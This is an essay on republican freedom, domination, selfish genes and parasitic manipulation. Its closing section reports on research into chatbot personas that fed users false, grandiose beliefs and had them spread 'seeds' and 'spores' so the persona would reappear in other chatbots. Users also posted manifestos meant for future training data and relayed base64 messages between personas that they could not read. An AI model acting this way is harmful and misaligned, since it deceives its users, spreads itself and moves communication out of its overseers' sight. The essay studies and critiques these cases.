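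He gives a more realistic version set in rural India. A young Dalit, a member of the group that the caste system treats as untouchable, draws water from a well that upper-caste villagers also use. He is strong and carries a knife, so he can defend himself against one attacker but not several. Then all the villagers come to reject caste and sincerely regard him as their equal, and he stops thinking about the danger. But only their consciences prevent them from attacking him, and republicans say that a kind master's conscience isn't enough to make his slave free.

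If that is right, nobody is ever free in the republican sense, because some group could always overpower you. Republicans can't easily deny that such groups have real power, because they rely on that power when they say that citizens prevent the state from dominating them by being ready to resist it together. Simpson concludes that we have to drop the demand for external control and accept that our freedom partly depends on other people's virtue.

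In reply, Lovett and Pettit distinguish a group that could act from a group that might become able to. They imagine a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Many people live nearby, and any two of them could attack her successfully. But even if two of them wanted to, they couldn't do it together unless each knew that the other wanted to, knew that the other knew this, and so on, and unless they shared some idea of where and when to meet. In a decent society, even raising the subject is risky. So the pair might come to dominate her, but they don't dominate her yet.

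By contrast, each customer of a whites-only café in the segregated American South knew that the others would back anyone who told a Black man to leave. They dominated him even if they let him stay. Citizens can likewise control a government if they know that others will support them when they protest, but this doesn't mean they are also ready to gang up on a random neighbour.

This answers Simpson for strangers in a park, but it is less convincing for his village. Lovett and Pettit count a group as able to interfere if its members, should they come to want to, would know that the others wanted to and know how to do it. That may well be true of villagers who meet at the well every day, even if they have all rejected caste. Unless police from outside would punish an attack, the Dalit still depends on his neighbours' good character. Lovett and Pettit also admit that the slave with three masters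 may have reason to fear them before they are able to act together, because they could so easily become able. They say he then has the probability of domination to fear, so they need probabilities too. Moen (2023), in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, thinks republican freedom may be possible, but that its standard of protection is too vague for us to be sure.

None of this makes the kind master's slave free. The master needs no accomplice, and he knows what he can do. But if we have to trust our neighbours' consciences anyway, we might ask why we can't trust the master's. Carter and Shnayderman raise a similar question with the example of Mark, whose wife could easily stab him with a kitchen knife while he naps. They are criticising Christian List and Laura Valentini's view that a constraint can make you unfree however improbable it is and whether or not it is arbitrary. They argue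 that this view implies Mark is as unfree as a slave.

Pettit can say that the wife would go to prison for stabbing Mark, while the master could do as he liked without being punished. Carter and Shnayderman object that being stabbed takes away your freedom whether or not the attacker is punished. That is true of an actual stabbing, but we are comparing powers that nobody uses. The law protects Mark from his wife but upholds the master's power over the slave, which seems a good reason to regard only the slave as living under someone else's power.

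### Is she unfree or inferior?

Kolodny (2023) argues in *The Pecking Order* that much of what we say about freedom in politics is really about inferiority. On his view, we object to anyone standing above us as a master stands above a slave. The woman in the cottage can therefore complain that she is her master's inferior even if he is certain never to interfere with her.

Not every inequality of power gives someone this complaint. Icardi notes in *Relations of Inferiority* that Kolodny doesn't think a pupil necessarily has a claim against being in some ways below her teacher. Kolodny thinks a hierarchy is less objectionable, or not objectionable at all, if it is brief, covers only part of life, is easy to leave, or exists between people who are otherwise equals. Slavery has none of these features, whereas the pupil goes home each afternoon and will leave school in a few years.

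Pettit replies that domination and inferiority are two different complaints. Inferiority, as Kolodny describes it, requires the people involved to register it in some way, either by the stronger party using or welcoming his power or by the weaker party submitting to it. Pettit infers that the stronger party can end the inferiority, but not the domination, by refusing to use or endorse his power.

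Suppose the law forbids masters to free their slaves, as it did in some Southern states shortly before the Civil War. The kind master is ashamed of his position. He tells the woman he owns that he is no better than she is, and she believes him and argues with him as she would with anyone. If Pettit reads Kolodny correctly, this man's power over her no longer makes her his inferior, though her neighbours may still look down on her because she is a slave. But he could still sell her, so republicans seem right that she has something left to complain about, even if she should complain to the legislature rather than to him.

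The giant is another case where only one of the two complaints applies. If he lives alone and has no dealings with the people below, he could still crush them, but he isn't their superior in any social hierarchy. Kolodny also thinks that only individual people can be superior or inferior to one another. So although the empire dominates its colonists on Pettit's view, it can't be their superior on Kolodny's, though its officials might be.

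I don't think the example of slavery can decide between Pettit's view and Carter and Kramer's, because slavery is wrong in so many ways. The case of the ashamed master is more useful because it removes most of the inferiority but keeps his power. If he seems to be a threat to the woman's freedom, that supports Pettit. If he seems to be only a remote danger, Carter and Kramer can explain that by the low probability that he will ever sell her.

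### When does the slave become free?

Nozick (1974), in *The Tale of the Slave*, describes nine cases and asks you to imagine that you are the slave.

| Case | What happens to you |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | A brutal master beats you whenever he feels like it |
| 2 | He beats you only for breaking his stated rules, and gives you some free time |
| 3 | He shares things out among his slaves according to need, merit and so on |
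| 4 | He requires only three days' work a week |
| 5 | He lets you work for wages wherever you like, but you must send him three-sevenths of them. He can change the share or call you back |
| 6 | He lets his 10,000 other slaves vote on what to take from you and what to forbid you. You have no vote |
| 7 | You may join their discussions and try to persuade them |
| 8 | They let your vote decide the issue if theirs are tied |
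| 9 | They count your vote along with their own |

Nozick, a libertarian, then asks which step made this no longer the tale of a slave. By the end, the 10,000 resemble a democratic state. According to an introduction to his work from Essential Scholars (2023), the tale is an argument that collective decisions violate people's rights, and that having a say doesn't help when only the majority's decision counts.

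Negative freedom increases gradually from the first case to the fifth, as the master beats you less and takes less of your time. It needn't change at all after that. If the 10,000 are stricter than he was, you may be less free in Case 9 than in Case 5. On this view, Nozick's question about which step ends the slavery has no exact answer, because freedom is a matter of degree.

On the republican view, nothing before Case 6 makes you free, because the master can take back everything he has given you. Even if he took none of your wages, you wouldn't be free, since he could start taking them again tomorrow. In Case 6 you only exchange one master for 10,000. In Case 9 you have the same vote as everyone else, but Pettit can deny that this is enough to make you free. He also requires laws that protect your basic liberties and a people ready to resist a government that ignores them, and the 10,000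 have promised you neither. So he can agree with Nozick that you are still a slave in Case 9 and deny that every democracy makes its citizens slaves.

The last step, from Case 8 to Case 9, doesn't change the outcome of any decision. If 10,000 people don't tie, one side wins by at least two votes, so adding yours can't alter the result. Your vote therefore matters only when they tie, as in Case 8. Yet many people would feel that something important had happened when the others put your ballot in the same box as theirs. Kolodny's view explains this feeling best. In Case 8 the others give you a special role as a favour, while in Case 9 you vote as one of them and nobody has a better vote than yours. The last step may therefore stop you being anyone's inferior without making you any freer.

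Nozick remarks that a single master might let his slave decide any question the master didn't care about. The master of the woman in the cottage cares about almost nothing she does, so she makes many decisions herself, but he could start to care about any of them.

### What taking a benefit adds

Most of us think Nozick's master, who takes three-sevenths of your wages, is worse than the kind master, who takes nothing. But taking your wages also leaves you with less to spend, so we need to separate the master's gain from your loss.

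Suppose two masters each make a slave dig one day a week. The first master sells the potatoes his slave plants. The second has his slave dig holes and fill them in, because he thinks idleness is bad for people. The work is equally hard, and the two masters have the same power. Only the first master profits from the work, but his slave is no less free than the other, and digging pointless holes seems, if anything, worse.

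Both slaves can demand compensation for the lost days, but the first can also demand the money from the potatoes. Her master has kept money he got by using power he should never have had, and he would owe it to her even if it came to more than she had lost.

A master can also profit without giving orders. Slave-owners often borrowed money using their slaves as security. If the kind master did this, the woman in the cottage could go on living as before, and he would have a cheaper loan. In practice, she would be at greater risk, because the lender could seize her if he didn't repay. If he were so rich that this could never happen, she would lose nothing, and he would have no more power over her than before. But he would now profit from owning her, and if the law later allowed him to free her, he would have a reason not to.

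## Genes and the bodies that carry them

A slave-owner can profit from a slave without giving her any orders, for example by using her as collateral for a loan. Some writers on evolution describe our relation to our genes in similar terms. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the zoologist Richard Dawkins called people and other animals "survival machines" for their genes, and ended the book by saying that we alone on earth can rebel against "the tyranny of the selfish replicators". Taken literally, these descriptions mean that molecules use and dominate everyone alive.

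### Replicators and vehicles

A replicator is anything that gets copied and whose features affect how often it gets copied. According to Mackie (1978), in *The Law of the Jungle*, a replicator can evolve by natural selection only if it can produce copies of itself, some of them with mistakes. The mistaken copies must produce copies in turn, and some copies must survive while others don't.

Genes meet these conditions, but individual animals don't, because sexual reproduction breaks up each animal's combination of genes. In *The Robot's Rebellion*, the psychologist Keith Stanovich (2004) points out that a person's genetic overlap with her descendants falls to one thirty-second by the fifth generation. He quotes Dawkins's example of Elizabeth II, who was a direct descendant of William the Conqueror but quite probably had none of his genes.

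Dawkins calls bodies "vehicles". A vehicle finds food, mates and escapes predators, and its success affects how many copies of its genes there will be. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould objected that natural selection can't act on genes directly, since whole bodies live or die. Dawkins (1981), in *In Defence of Selfish Genes*, agrees that genes affect their own copying only through bodies. But he says that all bodies die and only genes survive, as copies.

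Dawkins also explains what biologists mean by a gene "for" something. A gene for brown eyes accounts for the difference in eye colour between people who have it and people who have an alternative version, when they grow up in normal surroundings, but it doesn't make brown eyes by itself. He compares a set of genes to a cake recipe. Changing one word of the recipe may change the whole cake, even though no single crumb corresponds to that word.

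"Selfish" has a technical meaning too. In *The Selfish Gene*, something behaves altruistically if it improves another's chances of survival while reducing its own, and selfishly if it does the opposite, whatever its motives. Dawkins says an oak tree would be altruistic if it grew fewer leaves than was best for it and so let more light reach nearby saplings. A selfish gene is one whose effects lead to more copies of it and fewer of its alternatives. Such a gene can make an animal very unselfish. For example, a gene that makes mothers look after their young tends to survive because the young often carry it and are more likely to live than neglected infants.

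### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when a gene can spread even though it leaves its carrier with fewer offspring. Under his rule, the gene spreads when *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the number of offspring the carrier loses, *b* is the number her relatives gain, and *r* is how closely they are related to her. For a rare gene, *r* is roughly the chance that a relative has inherited the same gene from a shared ancestor. It is a half for full sisters, a quarter for half-sisters and an eighth for first cousins.

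Suppose a rare gene makes ground squirrels whistle when they see a predator. A squirrel with one copy draws attention to herself when she whistles, and as a result she has one fewer pup over her lifetime. Her warnings also save some of her relatives, who together have three more pups than they would have had.

The pup she lost had a one in two chance of carrying the gene, so its loss means half a copy fewer on average. If the relatives are full sisters, each has a one in two chance of carrying the gene, and a sister who carries it passes it to half her pups on average. Each extra pup therefore has a one in four chance of carrying it, so three extra pups add three-quarters of a copy on average.

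| Relatives who gain three pups | *r* | *rb* (*c* = 1) | Copies gained | Copies lost | Number of copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full sisters | 1/2 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | Rises |
| Half-sisters | 1/4 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.5 | Falls |
| First cousins | 1/8 | 0.375 | 0.19 | 0.5 | Falls |

So the gene spreads if she lives among sisters, even though she has fewer pups than a squirrel who keeps quiet. These numbers are invented, but the biologist Paul Sherman found in 1977 that female Belding's ground squirrels gave alarm calls more often when they had relatives nearby.

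The squirrel doesn't have to know any of this. She may whistle because she is frightened or fond of her sisters. In Dawkins's terms she is altruistic and the gene is selfish, and both words refer to numbers of survivors.

### The t-haplotype

The squirrel's sisters benefit from her loss, but some genes spread without benefiting their carrier or its relatives. The best-known example in mammals is the t-haplotype, a block of genes on chromosome 17 that house mice usually inherit together.

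A male mouse with one copy of an ordinary gene passes it to about half his pups, but a male with one copy of the t-haplotype, a block of genes usually inherited together, typically passes it to 90 per cent or more. Some genes in the block damage all his developing sperm, and another protects the sperm that carry the block, so those sperm fertilise nearly all the eggs. Females pass the block on at the ordinary rate.

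Many versions of the t-haplotype kill embryos that have two copies, and others make males with two copies sterile. If two carriers of a lethal version mate, and the male passes it on 90 per cent of the time and the female half the time, 45 per cent of their embryos get two copies and die. The t-haplotype spreads while it is rare, because most carriers then mate with non-carriers and lose no embryos this way. As it becomes more common, these deaths limit its spread.

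A biologist who says that the t-haplotype works against the mouse's interests is measuring those interests by how many descendants he has, and there is no reason to think that the mouse cares about that. Damaged sperm needn't cause him pain or interfere with anything he is trying to do, and he loses much less than the embryos do.

### The dispute in *Philosophy*

Mackie, a moral philosopher, introduced Dawkins's ideas to readers of the journal *Philosophy* with one of Dawkins's own examples. Some birds have dangerous ticks on their heads that they can't reach themselves. "Suckers" remove ticks from any bird that needs it. "Cheats" let others groom them but never groom others. If these are the only two types, cheats always do better and suckers die out, even if the ticks then kill all the cheats. "Grudgers", which Mackie described as "rather like you and me", groom strangers but refuse to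 groom any bird that has failed to return the favour. Once there are enough grudgers, they drive out the cheats. Mackie added that if the birds lived in isolated groups, the groups of cheats might die out and grudgers might take over their territory. He thought this was a kind of selection between groups, which Dawkins had said doesn't happen.

In *Gene-juggling* (1979), the philosopher Mary Midgley wrote angrily that "genes cannot be selfish or unselfish, any more than atoms can be jealous." She argued that selfishness is a kind of motive and that self-interest requires a self. She accused Dawkins of using imaginary motives in genes to persuade people that their own motives were selfish, and quoted his advice to teach generosity "because we are born selfish". She also thought his examples were unlike any real animal. Social animals, she argued, don't groom every stranger or track who owes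 them what. They mostly help their young, who never repay them, and they do it out of affection.

Dawkins replied that he had defined his terms and that she had ignored the definition. He compared his usage to that of physicists, who say that some particles have "charm" without being taken to mean that particles are charming. He said that he had never claimed people were selfish at heart, and that affection did not count against a theory about why affectionate animals exist. He answered her point about the birds by saying that all models are simplified. Mackie (1981) also replied to her in *Genes and Egoism*.

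Midgley (1983), in *Selfish Genes and Social Darwinism*, apologised for losing her temper and allowed that Mackie had drawn only modest conclusions. But she didn't accept Dawkins's defence of the word "selfish". She argued that nobody could confuse "charm" in physics with the ordinary word, whereas "selfish" appears in Dawkins's book alongside "ruthless" and "tyranny", so readers will naturally understand it in its ordinary sense. She asked why he didn't say "self-replicating" if he meant only that genes get themselves copied.

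Dawkins was right about the biology, and Midgley's first article misread him. But his definition of selfishness can't support his talk of tyranny. An oak that shades the saplings below it by growing as many leaves as it can is selfish by his definition, but nobody would say that it tyrannises them. Calling genes tyrannical requires the everyday meaning of "selfish", which Dawkins told us to set aside. He later regretted part of the wording, and in the introduction to the 2006 edition he asked readers to delete the sentence about our being born selfish.

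### Influence without fate

Midgley also worried about fatalism, because people who think their genes have programmed them might conclude that there is no point in trying to behave better. Dawkins had told his readers to resist their genes, but Midgley pointed out that he didn't explain who would be doing the resisting if our genes had made us entirely.

Dawkins rejected this fatalism in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), arguing that genetic effects are generally no harder to change than effects of upbringing. People readily accept that a child who was taught mathematics badly can catch up with better teaching, but they despair if told that the child's difficulty is partly genetic. Other causes can typically strengthen, weaken or cancel a genetic influence on behaviour. Midgley called the chapter containing this argument admirable.

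His hypothetical "gene for reading" illustrates this. Suppose one version of a gene caused a brain lesion that prevented people from learning to read. By the usual convention, the normal version would count as a gene for reading. But a child who had it would still need lessons, and the gene wouldn't determine what she read as an adult.

In a note to the 1989 edition of *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins answered the question of who "we" are. He wrote that our brains are separate enough from our genes to rebel against them, and that we do so in a small way whenever we use contraception. This doesn't require a part of us that our genes didn't help build, because we can use abilities they helped produce to stop them from being copied.

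### Stanovich's robots

Stanovich turned the idea of rebellion into a theory of rationality. He distinguishes what serves our genes, by producing more copies of them, from what serves us as individuals. The two usually coincide because a dead or sick animal rarely reproduces, but Prospect's review of the book gives examples where they differ. A taste for fat and sugar helped our ancestors survive when food was scarce, but it can make people ill in a rich country. Sex is pleasurable because that led to more offspring, but couples who use contraception have the pleasure without the offspring.

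According to Stanovich, the human mind has two kinds of process that can conflict. Automatic processes work fast and without conscious thought, as when we recognise a face or reach for a doughnut. Analytic reasoning is slow, but it lets us realise that we don't, on reflection, want the doughnut, and overrule the impulse.

Stanovich explains why analytic reasoning exists by comparing close with loose direction, according to Blackmore's review of *The Robot's Rebellion*. The genes of a bacterium may fix precisely how the cell responds to each situation, which Stanovich calls a short leash. Animals that live longer meet situations too varied for a fixed list of responses, so they have general goals and some intelligence. People, on this view, are on a very long leash. Similarly, NASA's engineers couldn't steer a Mars explorer the way a driver steers a car, because signals took too long to arrive,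 so they had to give it goals and let it work out what to do.

But overruling an impulse isn't always a rebellion against genes. Walter (2006), in a review of *The Robot's Rebellion*, mentions people who prefer a lottery with eight winning tickets in a hundred to a lottery with one in ten. This preference is a mistake, but it is hard to see how it would help spread anyone's genes, so people who correct it may just be doing better arithmetic.

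Reflection isn't always a better guide than feeling. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn wants to help his friend Jim escape from slavery, although he has been taught that this is wrong. His spontaneous sympathy is better than his principles. Stanovich says that Huck had picked up those principles without ever examining them. But Midgley had already warned that people who regard their feelings as devices put in them by something alien will distrust the good ones too. She thought we can improve our feelings only if we first acknowledge them as our own.

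Blackmore asks why we should side with the vehicle. She and Stanovich agree that there is no inner self apart from the brain and body, so she sees no special reason to put a person's goals before those of the ecosystem, or before great science and literature. This is a fair challenge to a theory that assigns "interests" to genes, ideas and people and then has to choose between them. It is less of a problem if genes and ideas have no interests. Unlike a person with a toothache, a stretch of DNA can't be better or worse off.

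### Do genes steer anyone?

Controlling someone requires a goal, information about the result, and a way to correct her behavior. Many systems in our bodies meet these conditions. For example, a woman who hasn't eaten for hours gets hungry, eats, and stops when she is full. Her genes are involved throughout, since cells switch genes on and off in response to hormones and even when she learns.

But these systems regulate things like energy and temperature. Nothing in her body tracks how many copies of her genes reach the next generation and changes her behaviour if there are too few, so she can take the pill for twenty years without triggering any correction.

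Some people long for a child more and more as the years pass. This longing may look like such a correction, but it responds to whether they have a child to look after, and they may satisfy it by adopting one, who inherits none of their genes. They want a child, not more copies of their genes, although the longing may well have evolved because it usually led their ancestors to have more children.

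Natural selection responds to results, since a version of a gene that leads to fewer copies becomes rarer. But it works by changing which people are born later, and it can't change what anyone alive is doing. It also has no target, unlike a thermostat, which has a setting. Selection favours whatever gets copied, even a t-haplotype that kills embryos.

The Mars explorer analogy therefore makes genes seem more like controllers than they are. NASA's engineers receive pictures from Mars and can send new instructions if the robot goes the wrong way. Genes are more like Mele's goddess after she has placed the zygote, except that they never had a plan. Even the bacterium's short leash is misleading, because it describes how much of the cell's behaviour its design fixes in advance. A clockwork toy that can do only one thing is on a very short leash in this sense, but nobody steers it once it is wound.

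Genes can still strongly influence behaviour. The biologists Jan-Niklas Runge and Anna Lindholm reported in 2018 that young wild mice with the t-haplotype were more likely to leave the population where they were born. This may help the t-haplotype spread, because it does best where few mice have it. But the t-haplotype doesn't track where a mouse goes or redirect it if it heads for a barn full of other carriers.

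The comparison supports the idea that something can gain from what a creature does without controlling the creature. Whether this amounts to using the creature depends on what we count as a gain.

### Exploitation and domination without aims

According to Vrousalis, the buyer who got a poor man's coat for very little exploited him without knowing it. So genes' lack of intentions doesn't by itself show that they can't exploit us.

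The buyer, though, is warmer for having the coat. A gene gains only in the sense that there are more copies of it, which is no better for any of them. If that is enough for use, then a catchy tune also uses the people who hum it. Dawkins accepts something like this, since he treats tunes, fashions and ideas as "memes", replicators that spread from brain to brain by imitation. Mackie explains that belief in hell fire may be widespread simply because it spreads well, whether or not it benefits believers. This may help explain why beliefs spread, but it leaves out what makes exploitation objectionable. We can tell the buyer to pay a fair price, or blame him for refusing, but we can't do either with a gene.

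Midgley also objects that genes are parts of us. We can say that people use cars because a driver and her car are separate things, but it makes less sense to say that parts of an animal use the whole animal. Midgley argues that a parasite and its host must be distinct individuals, so if everything in our minds belonged to parasites, there would be nobody left for them to live on. The t-haplotype shows that parts of an animal can work against the rest of it, but a tumour can do this too, and we don't say that it exploits the patient.

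Domination is even harder to attribute to genes. They aren't agents, as Pettit and Lovett require dominators to be, and they have no will, so they can't interfere with anyone at will. Consider a woman who has inherited the gene for Huntington's disease, which usually begins to damage the brain in middle age. The disease will eventually take away most of her abilities, including some of her ability to govern her own life. This is a terrible loss, but it resembles the farmer's ruin by bad weather. If her insurer or employer can find out about the gene and drop her for it, however, that insurer or employer has power over her.

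Gädeke and Hasan think that social systems can dominate people, but their view gives little support to Dawkins's phrase. A social system consists of what people do to one another, and together they could do something else. A DNA sequence isn't an arrangement that people maintain together, although how we treat those who carry it is.

### When people can refuse to reproduce

If we ignore these difficulties and treat genes and people as two parties, contraception greatly changes their relative power. A woman who decides not to have children stops passing on her genes through her own body, and her genes cannot prevent this. Couples who know they carry a disease gene can have embryos tested and choose one without it. In this sense, people have far more power over what happens to their genes than their genes have over their choices.

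Her refusal doesn't remove the copies of her genes in her brothers and sisters, or in millions of strangers. Selection also continues among people who use contraception. When sexual desire no longer reliably leads to children, people with any inherited tendency to want children for their own sake will tend to leave more descendants. Over many generations, this might make people keener to become parents and leave fewer people like the childless woman, though nobody would have forced her to do anything.

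A woman's ability to refuse to have children also depends on other people. If her husband throws away her pills, or the state bans them, she may have children she didn't want, and her genes will be copied as a result. Blaming a tyranny of replicators would be a mistake here, because her husband or the government made the decision and could have decided otherwise.

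## Parasites that feed, parasites that steer, and chatbot personas compared with them

Midgley's objection that a part of an animal can't exploit the whole doesn't apply to parasites, because a parasite is a separate creature from its host. Parasites differ greatly in what they do to their hosts. A tick climbs onto a deer, drinks its blood for a few days and drops off. Its saliva dulls the bite and stops the blood from clotting, but the deer grazes and runs much as it otherwise would. The tick uses the deer roughly as the night nurse used her patient. A jewel wasp does something quite different to a cockroach.

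### The jewel wasp

The wasp's larva has to feed on a live cockroach, so its mother must catch one without killing it. She stings it in the thorax, which paralyses its front legs for a few minutes, and then pushes her stinger through its neck into its head. The cockroach grooms itself for about half an hour. For several days afterwards it can move, but it rarely starts walking on its own. The wasp takes hold of an antenna and leads it to a nest, lays an egg on its leg and seals the entrance. The larva hatches two or three days later, feeds on the cockroach and pupates inside it. According to *Suppression of host nocifensive behavior by parasitoid wasp venom*, the cockroach doesn't resist when the wasp breaks off its antennae to drink from the stumps, or when the larva bites through its skin.

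Gal and Libersat (2010), in *A Wasp Manipulates Neuronal Activity in the Sub-Esophageal Ganglion*, suspected that the venom does this by acting on the sub-esophageal ganglion, a cluster of nerve cells in the head. When they removed this ganglion before the sting, wasps stung the head for 196 seconds on average, compared with 39 seconds after a sham operation. Cutting the nerves between the ganglion and the thorax made no difference, so the wasps seemed to be searching for the missing tissue.

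They then tried to produce the same behaviour without a wasp. When they injected procaine, a local anaesthetic, into the ganglion, the time cockroaches spent walking in a ten-minute trial fell from 4.4 minutes to 0.4. The cockroaches walked normally an hour later. Venom milked from wasps had a similar effect. Cockroaches with venom in the ganglion walked for 0.1 minutes, compared with 7 minutes for the controls, and fled only 1.5 centimetres when touched, compared with 27 centimetres.

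Later work found that about four-fifths of the venom goes into a different part of the head, mostly in and around the central complex, which helps to start and direct walking. Rana, Adams and Libersat (2023), in *Parasitoid wasp venom re-programs host behavior*, recorded nerve cells there for two hours after injecting venom. Activity dropped for about ten minutes, recovered for up to twenty-five, and then fell again and stayed low. The three researchers also pointed out that procaine in the lower ganglion blocks signals passing through it from the rest of the brain, so the earlier procaine experiment couldn't show which part mattered more. A stung cockroach can still fly, swim and turn over from its back, so the venom doesn't simply paralyse it.

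The wasp meets all three conditions for control. She has a target, she gets information about the result, and she can correct the cockroach's course by pulling on its antenna if it veers off. She controls the sting in the same way. *Sensory Arsenal on the Stinger of the Parasitoid Jewel Wasp* describes sensors on the stinger that help her find the cockroach's brain. The venom only stops the cockroach from setting off on its own, and the wasp then provides the direction.

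The larva does most of the eating but, like a tick, doesn't steer its host. Its mother has already overcome the cockroach's resistance, controlling it so that the larva can use it as food.

### Ants and mice

Fungi of the genus *Ophiocordyceps* change their hosts' behaviour more slowly. Beckerson, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *The First of Us*, describe the usual sequence in ants. An infected ant communicates less with its nestmates, leaves the nest, climbs a plant and bites into it so firmly that it stays attached after death. The fungus then grows out of the body and releases its spores into the wind. In a species that nests in the canopy of a Thai rainforest, infected ants instead come down to bite the undersides of leaves near the ground (Hughes, Andersen and colleagues, 2011, *Behavioral mechanisms and morphological symptoms of zombie ants dying from fungal infection*).

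For *Three-dimensional visualization and a deep-learning model reveal complex fungal parasite networks*, Fredericksen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) mapped infected ants with an electron microscope. They found fungal cells throughout the body, including networks wrapped around the muscles, but none in the brain. In Penn State's account of the work, the biologist David Hughes compares the fungus to a puppeteer pulling a marionette's strings. The map shows that the fungus is well placed to affect the muscles, but it doesn't show that the fungus responds to where the ant is going, the way a puppeteer watches the puppet and adjusts the strings.

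Hughes also noted that the fungus may alter the brain chemically from outside. Beckerson and colleagues found that the fungus secretes a small protein that binds to a protein in nerve cells and could explain part of the change. Ants injected with it spent more time near pads soaked in citronella, which normally repels insects. They also clustered together and touched one another with their antennae less. An ant that can't smell properly may lose contact with its nest without anything controlling its movements. Other fungi do invade living brains, such as those of fruit flies, according to *Mechanisms behind the Madness*.

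*Toxoplasma gondii*, a single-celled parasite, can live in almost any warm-blooded animal but reproduces sexually only in cats. *Economic Holobiont* reports that infected mice lose their fear of cats and find the smell of cat urine attractive, which makes cats more likely to eat them. The parasite may disturb how mice process their surroundings in general, rather than their fear of cats specifically, since *Beyond Latency* reports that infected mice also move around more, dig less and pay less attention to new things.

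About a third of people carry *Toxoplasma*, and researchers have linked it to changes in human personality too. *Diseases Caused by and Behaviors Associated with Toxoplasma gondii Infection* reviews studies that found infected women more trusting, and infected men more suspicious and jealous, than uninfected people of the same sex. Other studies link infection to drug use and not wearing a helmet. But people who take risks may also be more likely to catch the parasite, for example by eating undercooked meat. In *Is Toxoplasma Gondii Infection Related to Brain and Behavior Impairments in Humans?*, Sugden, Moffitt and colleagues (2016) objected that many of these studies relied on patients or on whoever was easy to recruit. They tested a group representative of everyone born in one place and found little connection between infection and mental illness, impulsiveness or poor thinking. Even if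 the parasite does change human behavior, the change would rarely help it reach a cat, because house cats don't prey on people.

| Parasite | What it gets | Effect on the host's behaviour | Use or control? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tick | Blood | Very little | Use |
| Jewel wasp | Live food for her larva | The cockroach stops setting off by itself and goes where she leads | Control in order to use |
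| Wasp larva | Food | None needed, because the venom has already worked | Use |
| *Ophiocordyceps* | Food, and a good place to release spores | The ant leaves its nest and bites into a plant | Use, helped by changing behaviour; control by feedback unproven |
| *Toxoplasma* in mice | Somewhere to live, and a better chance of reaching a cat | The mouse is less wary of cats | Use, helped by changing behaviour; control by feedback unproven |

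A parasite by definition takes something from its host, so none of these parasites resembles the arranger who runs a man's life and gains nothing from it. As with genes, natural selection could have produced the last two parasites' effects even if no parasite ever detects that its host has gone the wrong way. Those effects therefore don't show that the parasites control their hosts more than the table indicates.

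### The Spiral Personas

In September 2025 Adele Lopez published *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, which applied the idea of parasitism to chatbot personas. A persona is a character, with a name and a way of talking, that a chatbot can keep up over a long conversation. Lopez had been looking into reports of people who lost touch with reality while using chatbots, and came to think these cases were part of a larger pattern in which some personas got their users to spread text that produced more personas of the same kind.

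Lopez searched by hand through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts, mostly on Reddit, and did not use AI in case it sabotaged the results. Lopez later said the records covered 115 specific cases, and estimated the total at between about two thousand and tens of thousands.

Lopez called these characters Spiral Personas because they wrote so much about spirals. They also wrote about recursion and their own consciousness, and often decorated their messages with alchemical symbols. Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025, a few after that, and then a sudden increase at the start of April. Most of them began with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024, so Lopez suspected that an update to the model on 27 March had caused the increase. OpenAI's better-known "sycophantic" update came at the end of April, too late to have started it.

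In the typical history Lopez pieced together, a user announces in April that an AI has "awakened". In May the user introduces it on Reddit with a long manifesto, mostly written by the AI. The user and the persona now call themselves a "dyad", and many of these relationships become romantic. In June they start a project together, and by July the AI is writing nearly all the user's comments. In August OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, and many users grieved as if a friend or lover had died. They campaigned for its return, and OpenAI restored it within days.

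The projects took several forms, which users often combined. Users posted "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Lopez tried a few in ChatGPT 5, and about half worked. Users also kept "spores", files describing a persona so that it could reappear in a new conversation or on another company's model. They founded forums, campaigned for AI rights, and published manifestos that were often explicitly meant to end up in the training data of future models.

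Some users relayed messages between two personas. In one conversation the messages switched to base64, an encoding that makes text unreadable at a glance. Lopez thought the users probably no longer knew what they were copying. The decoded messages included commitments to non-violence and to preserving life.

Lopez calls a persona parasitic only if it harms its user, whether or not the harm is intentional. The personas usually did harm by encouraging false beliefs, including an inflated sense of the user's own importance. Lopez judged most of the personas parasitic in this way, but thought that some did their users no harm and that one may have prevented a suicide.

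### How good is the evidence?

Searching public posts finds people whose personas led them to post, but misses those who had the same experience and kept quiet, and those who saw a seed and ignored it. Lopez listed drug use, mental illness, brain injury and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors, but had no comparison group, so we can't tell how much more common these were than among other Reddit users. The month-by-month history also simplifies the cases, since Lopez says the stages varied in timing and order.

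Lopez also had few full transcripts, so when a user posts a manifesto, we usually don't know whether the chatbot suggested it or the user asked for it. Lopez said little about what individual users falsely believed, partly to avoid exposing them to hostile attention. That was considerate, but it means readers have to trust the judgement that most of the cases were harmful.

Lopez took the similarity of the personas as possible evidence of what AIs want. A pseudonymous essay, *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026), objects that the models learned from largely the same texts and that users then copied from each other, so the personas are not independent evidence. It adds that GPT-4o started most of the cases, while other models mainly continued them. This suggests that OpenAI's training of that one model contributed a lot to these cases.

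### What is being copied?

In *Persona Parasitology*, Raymond Douglas (2026) asked what the comparison with parasites would predict if we took it seriously. He argued that the replicator is the pattern of text that gets copied between people and models, and that the persona is only a symptom of it, as a cough is of a cold. A persona may therefore be friendly, and even sincere, while belonging to a pattern that spreads by harming people. For the same reason, a persona's claim to manipulate people, such as the one reproduced in CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, should be no better evidence of what the text does to its readers than a friendly message.

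Douglas then applied a principle from biology. A parasite that spreads through long contact between hosts spreads less if it disables them too soon, whereas one that can survive outside a host can still spread after doing more damage. So he expected milder effects where a user has a private relationship with a persona for months, and worse effects where users recruit others online. Patterns that spread through training data could do the most harm, because the user only has to upload the manifesto once.

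He made four predictions. Distinct strains that specialise in different ways of spreading should appear within about a year. Features that help a pattern spread, such as campaigning for AI rights, should last, while spirals and alchemical symbols should be easier to replace. If companies filter out known versions, less obvious ones should appear within months. Finally, cases should divide into very mild and very harmful ones, with fewer in between, though he was least sure of this. He said it would count against his approach if everything still looked much the same in late 2026, or if personas commonly spread in several ways at once.

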